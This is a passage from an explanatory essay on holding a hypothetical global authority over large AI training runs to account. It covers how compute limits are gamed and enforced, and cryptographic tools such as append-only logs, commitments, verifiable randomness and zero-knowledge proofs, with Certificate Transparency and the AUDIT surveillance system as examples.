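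The burden may also fall unequally. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) examines groups that differ in how difficult or expensive it is for them to change how they appear. If the limit is 90 and a small company pays 2 per unit where a large one pays 1, the small company would have to pay 14 to bring a run of 97 down to the limit, and would abandon the run. The large company would pay 7 and carry on. A strict limit can therefore favour the authority's biggest licence holders even if no official intends it.

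Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimates of the spammers' costs were wrong. They also proved if the costs of disguise have no convenient structure, finding even a nearly optimal test can be computationally intractable. The authority would therefore need a fairly good idea of how evaders disguise their runs and what it costs them.

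### Vague standards

The authority could avoid giving evaders an exact limit to stay just below by banning "dangerously large" training runs and deciding afterwards which ones qualified. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers set before people act, from standards, whose content officials or judges set afterwards.

Rules tend to take less work when the same issue comes up often. If it takes 100 hours to work out whether a run is dangerous, doing this for 10,000 decisions a year takes a million hours, and companies need to do similar work to predict the answers. A rule requires the work only once. It still has to be simple enough to use, and Kaplow treats a rule's level of detail as a separate matter from when the work is done. One commenter on the 2022 chip controls complained that only a small group of experts could understand them and that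 other firms would "over-comply". The Bureau of Industry and Security disagreed in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), but simplified the text anyway.

A more basic objection to vague standards comes from the rule of law. People must be able to know what the law forbids before they act, or they can't obey it. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed unpublished, retroactive and unintelligible rules among the ways a ruler can fail to make law at all. American courts can strike down a criminal law that ordinary people can't understand, partly because vagueness invites arbitrary enforcement. By this argument, a company that stops at 9.9 × 10^26 has done nothing wrong. If its run is still dangerous, the authority should lower the limit for everyone rather than punish the company for complying with it.

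Advance notice of a new limit, however, can give people time to act before it applies. When companies asked for more time before new chip controls took effect, BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. For the same reason, the authority might bring a new limit into force at once, but it could exempt runs already under way.

A pure standard, such as a ban on "dangerously large" runs, gives almost all discretion back to the enforcer. An owner whose data centre has been shut down can't prove that her run was not dangerously large. At best, she can point to a larger run that the authority allowed, but officials can always name some difference between the two.

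Regulators can combine an exact limit with some discretion. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), BIS warned that year that chips below its density threshold might fall into a "gray zone" if they defeated the rule's original intention. Their makers might have to notify BIS before exporting them. The EU lets developers contest the presumption that a model above 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and lets the European Commission use listed criteria to designate a model below that limit. This combination leaves officials less discretion than a pure standard, especially if they must publish their reasons, because outsiders can count the exceptions and see who gets them.

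### Laws against splitting

A ban on splitting keeps the exact limit but changes what counts toward it. California's law counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. The authority could similarly add up all the runs that contribute to one model, wherever they take place.

How much discretion officials have depends on how they decide that two training runs should be counted together. If they check whether weights passed from one run to the other, a company can contest the finding with records that independent engineers can examine. A test of whether the company intended to avoid the limit requires officials to infer a motive, and nearly any company with two medium-sized runs could fall under suspicion.

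American law bans splitting cash deposits when the motive is to avoid a report. The Internal Revenue Service used this ban to seize the bank accounts of small businesses whose money was legal, until it changed its policy in 2014. The owners could show that they had earned the money honestly, but this did not disprove the alleged motive. Congress restricted these seizures in 2019. A sole enforcer with the same power over data centres would have no legislature above it to correct the practice.

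### Checks below the limit

The authority could also leave the limit at 100 and randomly inspect runs that appear to be below it. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds such audits to the model. In the simplest version, a person stops gaming once her gain from it is no larger than the chance of detection multiplied by what she loses if caught.

Suppose that a company caught disguising its run loses the 10 it would have gained and pays a fine of 40, for a total of 50. A company just above the limit gains almost 10 by disguising its run, so a 20 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. A company with a run of 105 has to spend 5 on disguise, so a 10 per cent chance is enough. Checking a fifth of all runs would therefore deter every evader, if the checks always found the disguise, and honest companies would not have to shrink their runs.

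But inspectors make mistakes. If 1,000 honest companies each face a 20 per cent chance of a check, and one check in a hundred wrongly finds a violation, the authority will accuse two innocent companies a year. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that the best amount of auditing is the least that deters gaming. They also find that an institution that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, while a planner who cares about everyone prefers milder penalties and more checks. Raising the total loss from 50 to 1,000 would let the authority check only 1 per cent of runs and deter gaming equally well, but a false accusation might bankrupt a company.

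Random checks give officials access to companies that have apparently done nothing illegal. The checks need not give officials much discretion over whom to inspect, since outsiders can use the published odds to test for favouritism and harassment. Discretion over penalties is a separate danger, and to limit it the authority would need to publish a fixed scale of fines.

### Announcing what inspectors will check

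Disclosing what inspectors will examine sometimes deters violations at least as well as keeping it secret. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compares drivers on a road that police can only partly watch with pupils preparing for an exam that covers only part of the syllabus. He concludes that if learning takes pupils a lot of effort, teachers should tell them exactly what the exam will cover.

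The same reasoning applies to licence conditions. Suppose a licence imposes 100 safety duties, and inspectors have time to check 20 of them and fine a company 40 for each neglected duty they find. If the inspectors keep their choice secret, the expected fine for neglecting a duty is 8, so a company that saves 5 per neglected duty will perform all 100, while one that saves 10 will perform none. If the inspectors announce the 20 duties, both companies will perform those 20 and neglect the other 80.

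| Saving from neglecting a duty | Duties performed under silence | Duties performed after an announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 | 20 |

Announcing the checks works better when compliance is expensive and enforcement is limited, provided that the fine exceeds what the company saves by not complying. It also requires that the company, unlike the evader in the patrol game, cannot move its violation elsewhere. The authority should choose the 20 duties that matter most.

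Enforcers can also concentrate on particular offenders. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The dynamics of deterrence*, argue that concentrated sanctions can reduce violations with less punishment than random enforcement, especially after a warning. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, show that the best strategy can include occasional periods of intense policing, even when police choose them at random.

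Officials who announce each year's inspection target are still free to choose it, but they are easier to hold to their choice. If they promise to check chip inventories and instead search a critic's email, she can prove that they departed from the plan. No one could prove from the announcement that they chose chip inventories to spare a friend who was breaking other rules, although publishing a reason for each year's choice might make such favoritism harder to hide.

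### A public limit with secret settings

The remaining option is to publish the legal limit but hide the point at which inspectors act. Ferro (2026), in *Behavioral responses to fines*, studied speed cameras in Bogotá that work this way. The city posts the speed limit, but the cameras issue tickets at a different speed that drivers don't know. The training-run authority might likewise publish its limit of 10^27 operations and keep secret how far above it a measurement must be before inspectors respond.

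A secret setting can leak just as a patrol schedule can, and Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often work out a hidden test from its results. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) define the "price of opacity" as the extra error that results when people must guess at the test. They identify a condition under which secrecy does add error. When it holds, even an institution that cares only about accuracy should publish its test. Hardt and colleagues allow that secrecy may be necessary in other cases.

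Secret settings are less dangerous if they can only make enforcement more lenient. If the authority punishes a company for a run of 9 × 10^26, the company can still prove that it was under the public limit. But officials could act against a critic at 1.03 × 10^27 while letting an ally go as far as 1.15 × 10^27. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) accepts that tax audits and security screening may need some secrecy, but argues that designers can still build systems that prove they applied the same rules in every case. Without such proof, the critic has a weak complaint, because she did break the law and may be unable to find out about the ally's run.

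## Decision logs and commitments that cannot be rewritten

The critic's complaint would be stronger if she could show what the secret setting was on the day inspectors acted against her, and that the authority knew about the ally's larger run. An ordinary log wouldn't prove either point. Logs are just computer files, and Kroll and colleagues note that people can easily rewrite them to show events that never happened. Intruders often do this to hide how they got in. Officials could do the same to the authority's log, backdating a setting to make the action against the critic look routine.

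Cryptography can't stop officials from rewriting their own files, but it can let outsiders detect that they did.

### Hashes and commitments

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into a 32-byte hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one comma gives a completely different one, and no feasible amount of computing would find a second file with the same hash. If the authority printed the hash of its rulebook in the newspapers in January and released the rulebook in December, anyone could hash the released version and check that it was the same rulebook the authority had in January.

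A commitment fixes a record while keeping it secret. It has to be binding, so that the authority can't later open it to reveal a different record, and hiding, so that nobody can learn anything about the record before then. A plain hash is binding but may not be hiding. If evaders know that the secret setting is one of 21 values, from 1.00 × 10^27 to 1.20 × 10^27 in steps of 0.01 × 10^27, they could hash all 21 and see which one matches. The authority can prevent this by hashing the setting together with a long random string. It later publishes the setting and the string, which serves as the opening key.

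Inspectors acted against the critic at 1.03 × 10^27 but left an ally alone at 1.15 × 10^27. If the authority had committed in January to a setting of 1.10 × 10^27, opening the commitment would show that it broke its own rule by acting against her. If the setting was 1.02 × 10^27, the action against her followed the rule, but inspectors should also have acted against the ally.

Kroll and colleagues compare a commitment to a sealed envelope, except that people can copy it freely and nobody has to guard it. An agency can still publish a nonsense value that it can't open, lose the key, or refuse to reveal it. Outsiders would then know that something was wrong but not what. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could punish the agency and assume the worst about the missing file, much as American courts may do when someone destroys evidence. This works only if the agency can't ignore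 the oversight body.

The authority might also publish ten commitments to ten different settings and later open the most convenient one. To prevent this, it should publish only one commitment per period, and every decision should cite it.

### One value for 10,000 decisions

A hash tree summarises a whole log in one value. A computer hashes each decision, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. With four decisions, the tree looks like this:

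```
              root
            /      \
          g          h
         / \        / \
        a   b      c   d
        |   |      |   |
        1   2      3   4     (decisions)
```

Suppose decision 3 closes a data centre, and the owner wants to check that the log contains it. She hashes her copy of the decision to get c. The authority sends her d and g. She computes h from c and d, and then the root from g and h. If her result matches the published root, the log contains her decision exactly as she received it. She doesn't need to see the other decisions.

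For 10,000 decisions, the tree needs 14 levels of pairing, because 2^13 is only 8,192 and 2^14 is 16,384. Proving that any one decision is in the log therefore takes 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a century of decisions would need 20.

The entries can be commitments instead of readable decisions, so the log can include secret cases. The authority can give each owner the opening key to her own entry and leave the rest sealed.

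### Proving that a new log extends an old one

The authority adds decisions every day and publishes a new root each time. A reader who kept yesterday's root will want to check that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order.

Suppose three new decisions join the four in the diagram. The computer reduces the new ones to a single hash, l, then hashes the old root together with l to get the new root. The authority sends l to the reader, who hashes it with the root he kept and checks that the result matches the new root. If officials had altered decision 2 in the meantime, the left half of the tree would no longer produce the old root, and they could not find a value of l that made the reader's result match the new root.

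Most old logs don't form such a neat half of the new one, so the proof usually takes more hashes. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) gives an upper bound that works out to 15 hashes for a log of 10,000 entries. A log that can always supply this proof is append-only, meaning that people can add entries but can't delete or change one without detection. Somebody has to keep the old roots, but a year of daily roots takes less than 12 kilobytes.

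### Split views and witnesses

An operator could pass all these tests and still deceive people by keeping two logs. The authority might show the owner a log that contains the order closing her data centre and show journalists one that doesn't. Each log would have its own root and grow correctly from day to day.

Laurie, Langley and Kasper wrote that users could detect this efficiently by comparing roots. A revised version of the standard, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, is more cautious. It says that a log can defeat auditing by showing different views to different people, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party until they have some further safeguard. Comparing roots is easy, but it only works if people do it. Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs*,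 observed that users' software had no way to check that a log was behaving consistently, and proposed "gossip" as a remedy.

If the owner and a journalist hold roots for logs of the same length, the roots should be identical. If the lengths differ, they can ask for a proof that the longer log extends the shorter one, which the authority can't give if it has shown them conflicting logs. If the authority signed both roots, they are evidence of the deception, whoever produces them. No later log can extend both versions, so the authority can't merge them afterwards and would have to keep the two audiences from ever comparing roots.

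Witnesses make the comparison routine. A witness is an independent body that remembers the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking that the new log extends the old. Readers reject any root with too few signatures. Suppose there are nine witnesses and readers require seven signatures. Two conflicting roots would need 14 signatures, so at least five witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does. If readers required only five signatures, one corrupt witness might be enough to get both roots accepted. But a higher requirement also makes the log easier to block. If readers require seven signatures, any three witnesses can halt the log by refusing to sign.

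Newspapers, universities, national governments and AI companies can all afford to do this work. It is harder to keep them independent of an authority that can switch off their computers. Printing the root in newspapers would help, because the authority can't alter copies that people already have at home.

### Certificate Transparency

Websites have used append-only logs since 2013 in a system called Certificate Transparency. A browser connecting to a bank's website relies on a certificate, in which a company called an issuer states that a particular encryption key belongs to that site. Browsers trust many issuers, and if any of them certifies the wrong key, by mistake or on purpose, someone else may be able to pose as the bank.

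Issuers therefore send certificates to public logs. In the original design, the log immediately returns a signed receipt, in which its operator promises to add the certificate to the log's tree within a fixed time, usually 24 hours. Browsers that enforce the system reject certificates without receipts, so issuers have a strong reason to log them. According to a draft standard from the IETF, which develops internet protocols, browser policies often require at least two receipts per certificate. If the operator can't later prove that the log contains the certificate, anyone holding the receipt can use it to show that the operator broke its promise.

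The logs don't stop an issuer from making a false certificate, but they allow the site's owner to find it. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how the Croatian issuer Fina made twelve certificates without permission between February 2024 and August 2025, for an address that Cloudflare uses to help browsers find websites. Three were still valid when Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, alerted a public mailing list on 3 September 2025. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. But although the entries were in public logs, nobody who understood them raised the alarm until some nineteen months after the first certificate, and Cloudflare learned about the problem from other people.

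Specialist companies do much of the monitoring. When Valsorda (2024) announced a new type of log in *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API*, the monitoring company SSLMate connected its software to 15 such logs and soon reported a fault. Monitors can also produce too many warnings. In *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, Valsorda (2026) reports restoring access to a log that had gone offline and set off alarms, in order to prevent "alert fatigue".

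The system recently had to change because of its size. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, writes that the issuer Let's Encrypt now makes more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013. Its old logs cost nearly a million dollars a year to run, six months of entries took up 7 to 10 terabytes, and readers who tried to copy everything overloaded them. Several important logs elsewhere had also missed their deadlines for adding certificates. The new type stores the tree in small fixed files that are easy to copy, and it adds each certificate before returning the receipt, which removes the deadline. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* lists only logs of the new type as still running. MerkleMap, a monitoring service, refuses to support the new design. Its *Static Certificate Transparency* calls the design a step backward and disputes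 the cost figures.

Storage would be a much smaller problem for the training-run authority. If each of its 10,000 annual decisions required a megabyte, a year's log would take up 10 gigabytes, about a thousandth the size of one of the larger six-month certificate logs.

Until recently, some certificates were never logged because customers could ask their issuer to leave them out. According to DigiCert (2026), Google's Chrome browser required issuers to log every certificate by 15 June 2026. DigiCert has logged all of its public certificates, including test certificates, since 1 June and no longer lets customers opt out. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) describes broader rules meant to make issuers' operations easier for outsiders to understand and audit.

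Browser makers can insist on all this because they decide which issuers their software trusts. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) says that Google may remove issuers that break its rules. Cloudflare reports that Chrome and Mozilla decided to stop trusting certificates that Entrust issued after November 2024, because of concerns about its compliance with security standards. Browser makers can also stop trusting a log that breaks the rules, since other logs can replace it.

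Nobody could drop a global enforcer in this way, but its founders could copy part of the arrangement. They could tell power companies, data centre owners and the authority's own inspectors to ignore any order without proof that it is in the log. An official who wanted a power company to cut off a data centre would then have to log the order or persuade the company to break the law. The company might still comply if it feared the official more than the law.

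### Fixing the rule before the cases arrive

A complete log could still record decisions that followed no consistent rule. The property that it would need to show is what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, which means that every case was decided under the same rule, fixed before the cases were known. They break it down into four requirements:

1. The decision-maker uses the same rule for every decision.
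2. It specifies the whole rule, and reliably records it, before it knows whom the rule will affect.
3. Anyone who has the rule and the facts of a case can reproduce the decision.
4. If the rule calls for random numbers, nobody with an interest in the outcome controls them.

The second requirement prevents a kind of cheating that an ordinary published rule allows. A corrupt tax office could choose the people it wanted to audit, guess what their tax returns would contain, and write a rule that would select them. If it has to publish a commitment to the rule far in advance, it has much less information on which to base those guesses.

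Advance commitment would be less effective for the training-run authority, because large data centres are few and officials know them well. In January they could write a rule that treats sites with a certain cooling system, floor area and power supplier as suspicious, knowing that the only site that fits belongs to a critic. Kroll and colleagues similarly point out that an office could single out many taxpayers by postal code, gender and month of birth. A commitment would prove that the rule was written before the decision, but people would have to read the rule to notice that it targeted someone.

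The third requirement suits software better than people. A program can give the same answer whenever someone runs it on the same facts, but an official weighing an informant's report may decide differently on another day. The authority could use this method for automatic decisions, such as flagging a site whose electricity use passes a fixed level, but the method couldn't make an official's judgement reproducible.

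### Random choices that the operator cannot steer

Random inspections protect against favouritism only if officials accept the first draw. Kroll and colleagues point out that a lottery's published code doesn't show whether the operator ran it once, fairly, or ran it many times and picked a result.

Suppose each site has a 10 per cent chance of an inspection each month, and an official wants a list that includes one critic's site and omits all four of an ally's. A fair draw has a 0.1 × 0.9^4, or about 6.6 per cent, chance of producing such a list, so if he kept redrawing he would need about 15 draws on average. A computer can do that in less than a second, and the final list would look normal. Records of visits over several years might reveal the pattern, but they couldn't show that any particular inspection was improper.

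The solution is to derive every random choice from one recorded number, called a seed, so that anyone who has the seed can repeat the draw. The operator must not be able to choose the seed. Adapting the method of Kroll and colleagues, the authority could run its inspections as follows:

1. In December it commits to a secret number for each month of the coming year.
2. On the first day of each month, a public ceremony with dice or lottery balls produces a second number.
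3. A program hashes the two numbers together with each site's registered identifier and converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Inspectors visit every site with a value below 0.1.
4. At the end of the month, the authority opens its commitment to that month's secret number, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

Evaders can't predict the visits without the secret number, although an employee who knows it could leak the list. Officials fixed the number before the ceremony, so they can't steer the visits. They also can't reorder the sites to get a result they prefer, because each site has a permanent identifier.

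The ceremony also needs protection. Someone could weight the dice, or put certain lottery balls in a freezer and pick out the cold ones. In one American lottery, an employee installed software on the computer that controlled the draw and used that software to buy winning tickets. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes random numbers every few minutes, but some people distrust them because the National Security Agency very likely put a back door in one of the institute's earlier standards. Kroll and colleagues recommend mixing numbers from several sources run by parties that distrust one another, since one honest party is enough to make the result unpredictable.

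The contributors should all commit to their numbers before anyone reveals one. Otherwise the last to reveal could choose a number that gives the result he wants. Even with commitments, he could work out the result before revealing his number and refuse to reveal it if he disliked the result, so the rules would also have to cover refusals.

Letting outsiders repeat the random draw can also expose informants. Inspectors can hide visits prompted by tips among random ones, but anyone who repeats the draw will see which sites it didn't select. If inspectors visited one of those sites, its manager can infer that somebody informed on her. The authority would have to keep part of the evidence sealed and prove that the draw was fair without revealing that part.

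### The Diversity Visa Lottery

The main example in *Accountable Algorithms* is the lottery through which the US State Department offers 50,000 permanent resident visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants. The department groups applicants into six regions, puts each group in random order, and takes a calculated number from the top of each list. Officials then check whether the winners are eligible.

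Some applicants suspect that the government favours certain people. This suspicion can endanger winners, who may face reprisals at home if others think the visa was a reward for secretly helping the United States. The department has also made real mistakes. The 2012 lottery initially produced incorrect results because of programming errors and lax management.

Publishing the program would not resolve these doubts. It apparently takes its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so another run would produce different winners. The department can't publish the list of applicants, because many don't want others to know they applied. It could publish anonymous record numbers, but officials could assign the winning numbers to their favourites afterwards.

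Kroll and colleagues propose that the department publish a commitment to its software well before the lottery and a commitment to all the applications. The department would create the seed in a public ceremony or with help from independent organisations. It would then prove that the committed software, run on the committed applications, gives the announced results. Each applicant could be confident that the department had followed the procedure, and a court could later open the records to check.

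The department could add invented applicants, and if one of them won, officials could give the place to anyone they liked. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that proving there are no extra entries is technically difficult, though some secure voting systems have methods for it. If the training-run authority had a fixed number of inspections each month, it could cheat in the same way by adding data centres that don't exist to its register to use up some of the visits. Unlike visa applicants, though, data centres are large buildings that journalists could go and look for.

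### The five abuses

An append-only log with witnesses would help with some of the abuses that outsiders want to detect much more than with others.

| Abuse | What the log can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the rules unannounced | A backdated rule, or a decision that cites the wrong version | A false measurement that makes the old rule seem to apply |
| Sparing friends | A deleted record, or a random visit that never took place | An investigation that nobody opened |
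| Targeting enemies on false grounds | Evidence that officials altered after the decision | Evidence that was false from the start |
| Acting off the record | A missing order, if the recipient kept a signed copy | An order given by telephone |
| Widening the mandate | The date and wording of each published change | Whether the change was justified |

People usually discover a missing entry because they hold a receipt for it and want it logged, but an ally whom inspectors have spared has no reason to check. A rule could require the authority to log a result for every registered site each month, even if the result is "no action". An inspector who wanted to spare an ally would then have to enter a false measurement under his own name, which is riskier than doing nothing because a colleague or a later inspection might contradict him.

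The log will preserve false entries as well as true ones. If officials invent an illegal run, the inclusion proof shows only that they made the accusation by a certain date and haven't changed it since. This still helps the owner somewhat, because they can't change their account when she finds an error in it. She could also publish a daily commitment to her own electricity and computing records. If officials later accuse her of an illegal run in March, she can open that month's records and show that she didn't write them in response. She might have falsified them in March, so a court would still need to compare them with the power company's figures. Outsiders might catch other false entries by asking the authority to open a random sample.

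An unjust rule that the authority applies evenly would pass every check. Suppose it publishes a rule that hosting a protest movement's website counts as preparation for a prohibited training run, and closes every data centre that hosts one. The rule came before the cases, officials applied it to everyone, and the log is complete. Kroll and colleagues say that procedural regularity doesn't make a policy good. The log would at least prevent the authority from claiming it had always had this power, since anyone could compare the current rules with those of five years earlier. If the authority published only commitments to its rules instead of their text, readers would see that the rules had changed but not that protest websites were now a target.

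## Proving that secret decisions followed the rules

The authority may want to keep some records sealed for decades, and until it opens them, a commitment shows only that they exist. Cryptographers can prove facts about a record while it stays sealed. The authority could use their methods to show how many data centres it closed last year without saying which ones, or that a decision followed from a secret setting without revealing the setting.

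### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) explains the idea with a story about a man who boasts that he can count the needles on a pine tree at a glance. His friend, a mathematician, secretly pulls off a handful and asks how many she is holding. If he can count the needles, he subtracts the new total from the old one and answers correctly. If she might be holding anything from 1 to 50 needles, a bluffer has a one in 50 chance of guessing right, and about a one in six million chance of doing so four times in a row.

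Such a proof needs three properties: completeness, soundness and secrecy. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement convinces the verifier. Soundness means that a prover with a false statement fails even if he cheats, except with a probability small enough to ignore. Secrecy means that the verifier learns only that the statement is true. Formally, she must have been able to produce everything she saw by herself, knowing only that the statement was true. The mathematician could have done this because all she hears is the number of needles in her own hand.

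In the 1980s cryptographers found ways to turn any ordinary mathematical proof about digital information into a zero-knowledge proof. In some versions the prover publishes one file that anyone can check without communicating with the prover.

This would greatly strengthen the complaint of the critic whom inspectors acted against at 1.03 × 10^27 while leaving an ally alone at 1.15 × 10^27. Suppose the authority commits to its secret setting in January. Every month it logs a sealed entry for each registered site, recording the largest run it measured there and whether it acted. With each entry it must publish a proof that it acted if, and only if, the measurement was above the setting. Acting against the critic requires a setting below 1.03 × 10^27, and leaving the ally alone requires one of at least 1.15 × 10^27. No setting fits both, so the authority can't produce valid proofs for both entries.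 The critic would notice that a valid proof was missing without learning the setting or the size of the ally's run.

Officials could still log a false measurement for the ally. Bamberger and colleagues warn that a proof about false data is meaningless, and that something outside the mathematics, such as an auditor or a court order, has to connect the data to the real world.

### Counting shutdowns without opening a case

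Outsiders may also want totals. A type of commitment called a Pedersen commitment lets them check a total without seeing any of the cases. The formula is

C = g^m h^r,

where g and h are public numbers, m is 1 if the decision was a shutdown and 0 if it wasn't, and r is a random number that serves as the opening key. The computer divides the result by a large prime number and keeps only the remainder.

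Here is an example with numbers far too small for real use: the prime is 23, g is 2 and h is 3.

| Decision | m | r | g^m h^r | Published remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shutdown) | 1 | 3 | 54 | 8 |
| 2 (no shutdown) | 0 | 7 | 2,187 | 2 |
| 3 (shutdown) | 1 | 5 | 486 | 3 |

Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so multiplying the three commitments gives a commitment to the total. The public calculates 8 × 2 × 3 = 48, which leaves a remainder of 2. The authority announces that there were two shutdowns and that the random numbers add up to 15. Anyone can then work out 2^2 × 3^15, see that it also leaves a remainder of 2, and accept the count. The same procedure works for 10,000 decisions.

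The individual commitments reveal nothing about the decisions. The 8 in the first row could also come from m = 0 and r = 10, so even someone with unlimited computing power couldn't tell whether decision 1 was a shutdown. But with numbers this small, the authority could also find that second opening and deny the shutdown. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can find a second opening. They also depend on nobody knowing which power of g equals h, because an official who knew it could open any commitment either way. Outsiders would have to make sure that the authority didn't choose g and h by itself.

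A correct total doesn't guarantee that every entry is valid. If the authority closed 400 data centres and added a dummy entry with m = −150, the total would come to 250 and pass the check. The authority therefore has to attach to each commitment a zero-knowledge proof that m is either 0 or 1. It can do this by proving that it knows an r for which C equals either h^r or g × h^r, without revealing which.

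Officials could also enter 0 for a site they had closed. But if they have to give each owner the key that opens her own entry, the owner of that site, who has a strong reason to check, would find the lie.

### Adding up figures that nobody will share

The Pedersen total works when one body holds all the records. If several bodies hold them and won't show them to each other, they can use multiparty computation, a joint calculation in which each participant contributes a secret number and learns only the final result and whatever they can infer from it.

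Suppose two of the authority's regional offices closed 7 and 12 data centres. Each office splits its number into three shares that look random but add up to the number, ignoring the thousands. It sends one share to each of three servers, and each server adds the two shares it receives.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum, ignoring thousands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 7 | 412 | 85 | 510 | 7 |
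| Shares of 12 | 300 | 951 | 761 | 12 |
| Server's total | 712 | 36 | 271 | 19 |

Pooling two servers' shares would reveal nothing about either office, because the missing share could make the sum anything. With only two offices, each could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's, so the method needs more participants to be of much use. Addition is the easy case, whereas counting the offices that closed more than ten sites would require the servers to exchange several rounds of messages.

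### AUDIT and sealed surveillance orders

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that combines these tools to monitor electronic surveillance in the United States. The system is called AUDIT, short for "Accountability of Unreleased Data for Improved Transparency" (MIT News, *Holding law-enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance*).

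American police can ask a judge to order a technology company to hand over a user's data. The judge often seals the order, and a gag order may stop the company from telling the user. In 2016 American law enforcement sent Google 27,850 requests for data, covering 57,392 accounts. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge who handled such cases, complained that courts forget to lift seals that were meant to be temporary. Targets can't appeal orders they don't know about, and companies would usually rather cooperate than pay for a legal fight. Outsiders can't measure how much surveillance there is. Smith proposed a public cover sheet for each order, and AUDIT extends his idea with cryptography.

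Three groups post to an append-only log:

| Who posts | What they post | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | A commitment to the order, with the date on which the seal expires | That an order exists, and that the court later unseals the same one |
| Police | A commitment to their request for data, with a zero-knowledge proof | That the request matches a judge's order |
| Company | A commitment to the data it supplied, with a zero-knowledge proof | That it supplied only what the order and the request covered |

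If the police had to name the order that their request matched, criminals might learn something from the link. AUDIT therefore also lets the police prove that the request matches one of a large group of orders, such as all those from the past month.

Frankle and colleagues assume that the police and companies may lie, and that the public includes criminals who want to know whether anyone is watching them. They trust the courts to follow the procedure, although judges may be forgetful and court staff may be curious about other courts' cases. AUDIT's protection depends heavily on that trust. In 2016 the authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under AUDIT he would have needed a judge's commitment to match his forged orders, which no judge would have made. If a judge had joined the scheme, every proof would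 have passed.

To produce national statistics, each judge splits her figures into twelve shares and sends one to each of the twelve federal appeal courts in the scheme. The courts' servers calculate the total, or the number of judges who exceeded some threshold, such as ten orders for data from Google. The judges' figures remain secret as long as at least one server is uncompromised. Judges can go offline after sending their shares. If they all had to take part in the calculation directly, one judge's lost connection would halt it.

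The measured costs are modest:

| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Total for 300 judges, all calculating together | Nearly 8 minutes |
| Total for 1,000 judges, through twelve courts | Under 20 seconds |
| Size of a proof, not counting the commitments | 287 bytes |
| Time to create a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Time to check a simple proof | A few milliseconds |
| Time to check a match with one of 1,000 orders | Up to 338 milliseconds |

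Threshold calculations took much longer than totals, up to tens of minutes. The team simulated the courts on a single computer with made-up data, and started timing the twelve-court calculation only after the shares had arrived, so a real network would be slower. Even so, computing time wouldn't stop the training-run authority from using proofs of this kind. At two minutes per proof, one such computer could cover 10,000 decisions a year in about two weeks, and a citizen could check all the proofs in under an hour.

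The proofs also require a one-time setup that uses secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could later prove false statements. Frankle and colleagues suggest that several reputable institutions perform the setup together, since it is safe as long as at least one of them is honest and destroys its part of the numbers. An authority that ran the setup alone could forge every proof it published, so outsiders would need to take part in the setup.

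### When the police and the company both keep quiet

If the police send a company a request that differs from the one they logged, the company can tell the judge, and the police can likewise report a dishonest company. But Frankle and colleagues admit that if the police and a company worked together, they could log nothing at all, or log a consistent set of lies, and nobody could detect it. As a fallback, they say the judge should ask for the matching log entries when prosecutors present the data as evidence at trial.

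That fallback fails if there is no trial, and MIT News reports that in many cases charges never follow. It would help even less against the training-run authority, because an official who telephones a power company to have a data centre cut off does not need evidence that would stand up in court.

In *SAMPL*, Panwar, Vishwanathan and colleagues doubt that even companies that hadn't agreed to collude with the police would report them, since the companies might fear retribution. They cite a US Justice Department inspector general's report that found phone company employees had given the FBI records after just a spoken or emailed request, because they believed the requests concerned major counterterrorism investigations. The employees thought they were helping, and companies might feel the same about an authority that protects the world from catastrophe.

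Panwar and colleagues also object that AUDIT's proofs show only that the police and the company know what the court ordered, not that they obeyed it. This is somewhat unfair, because AUDIT can prove that the email address in a request is the same as the one in the order. But the proofs that Frankle and colleagues built and tested only match one sealed value with another, so the data that a company hands over could still be different.

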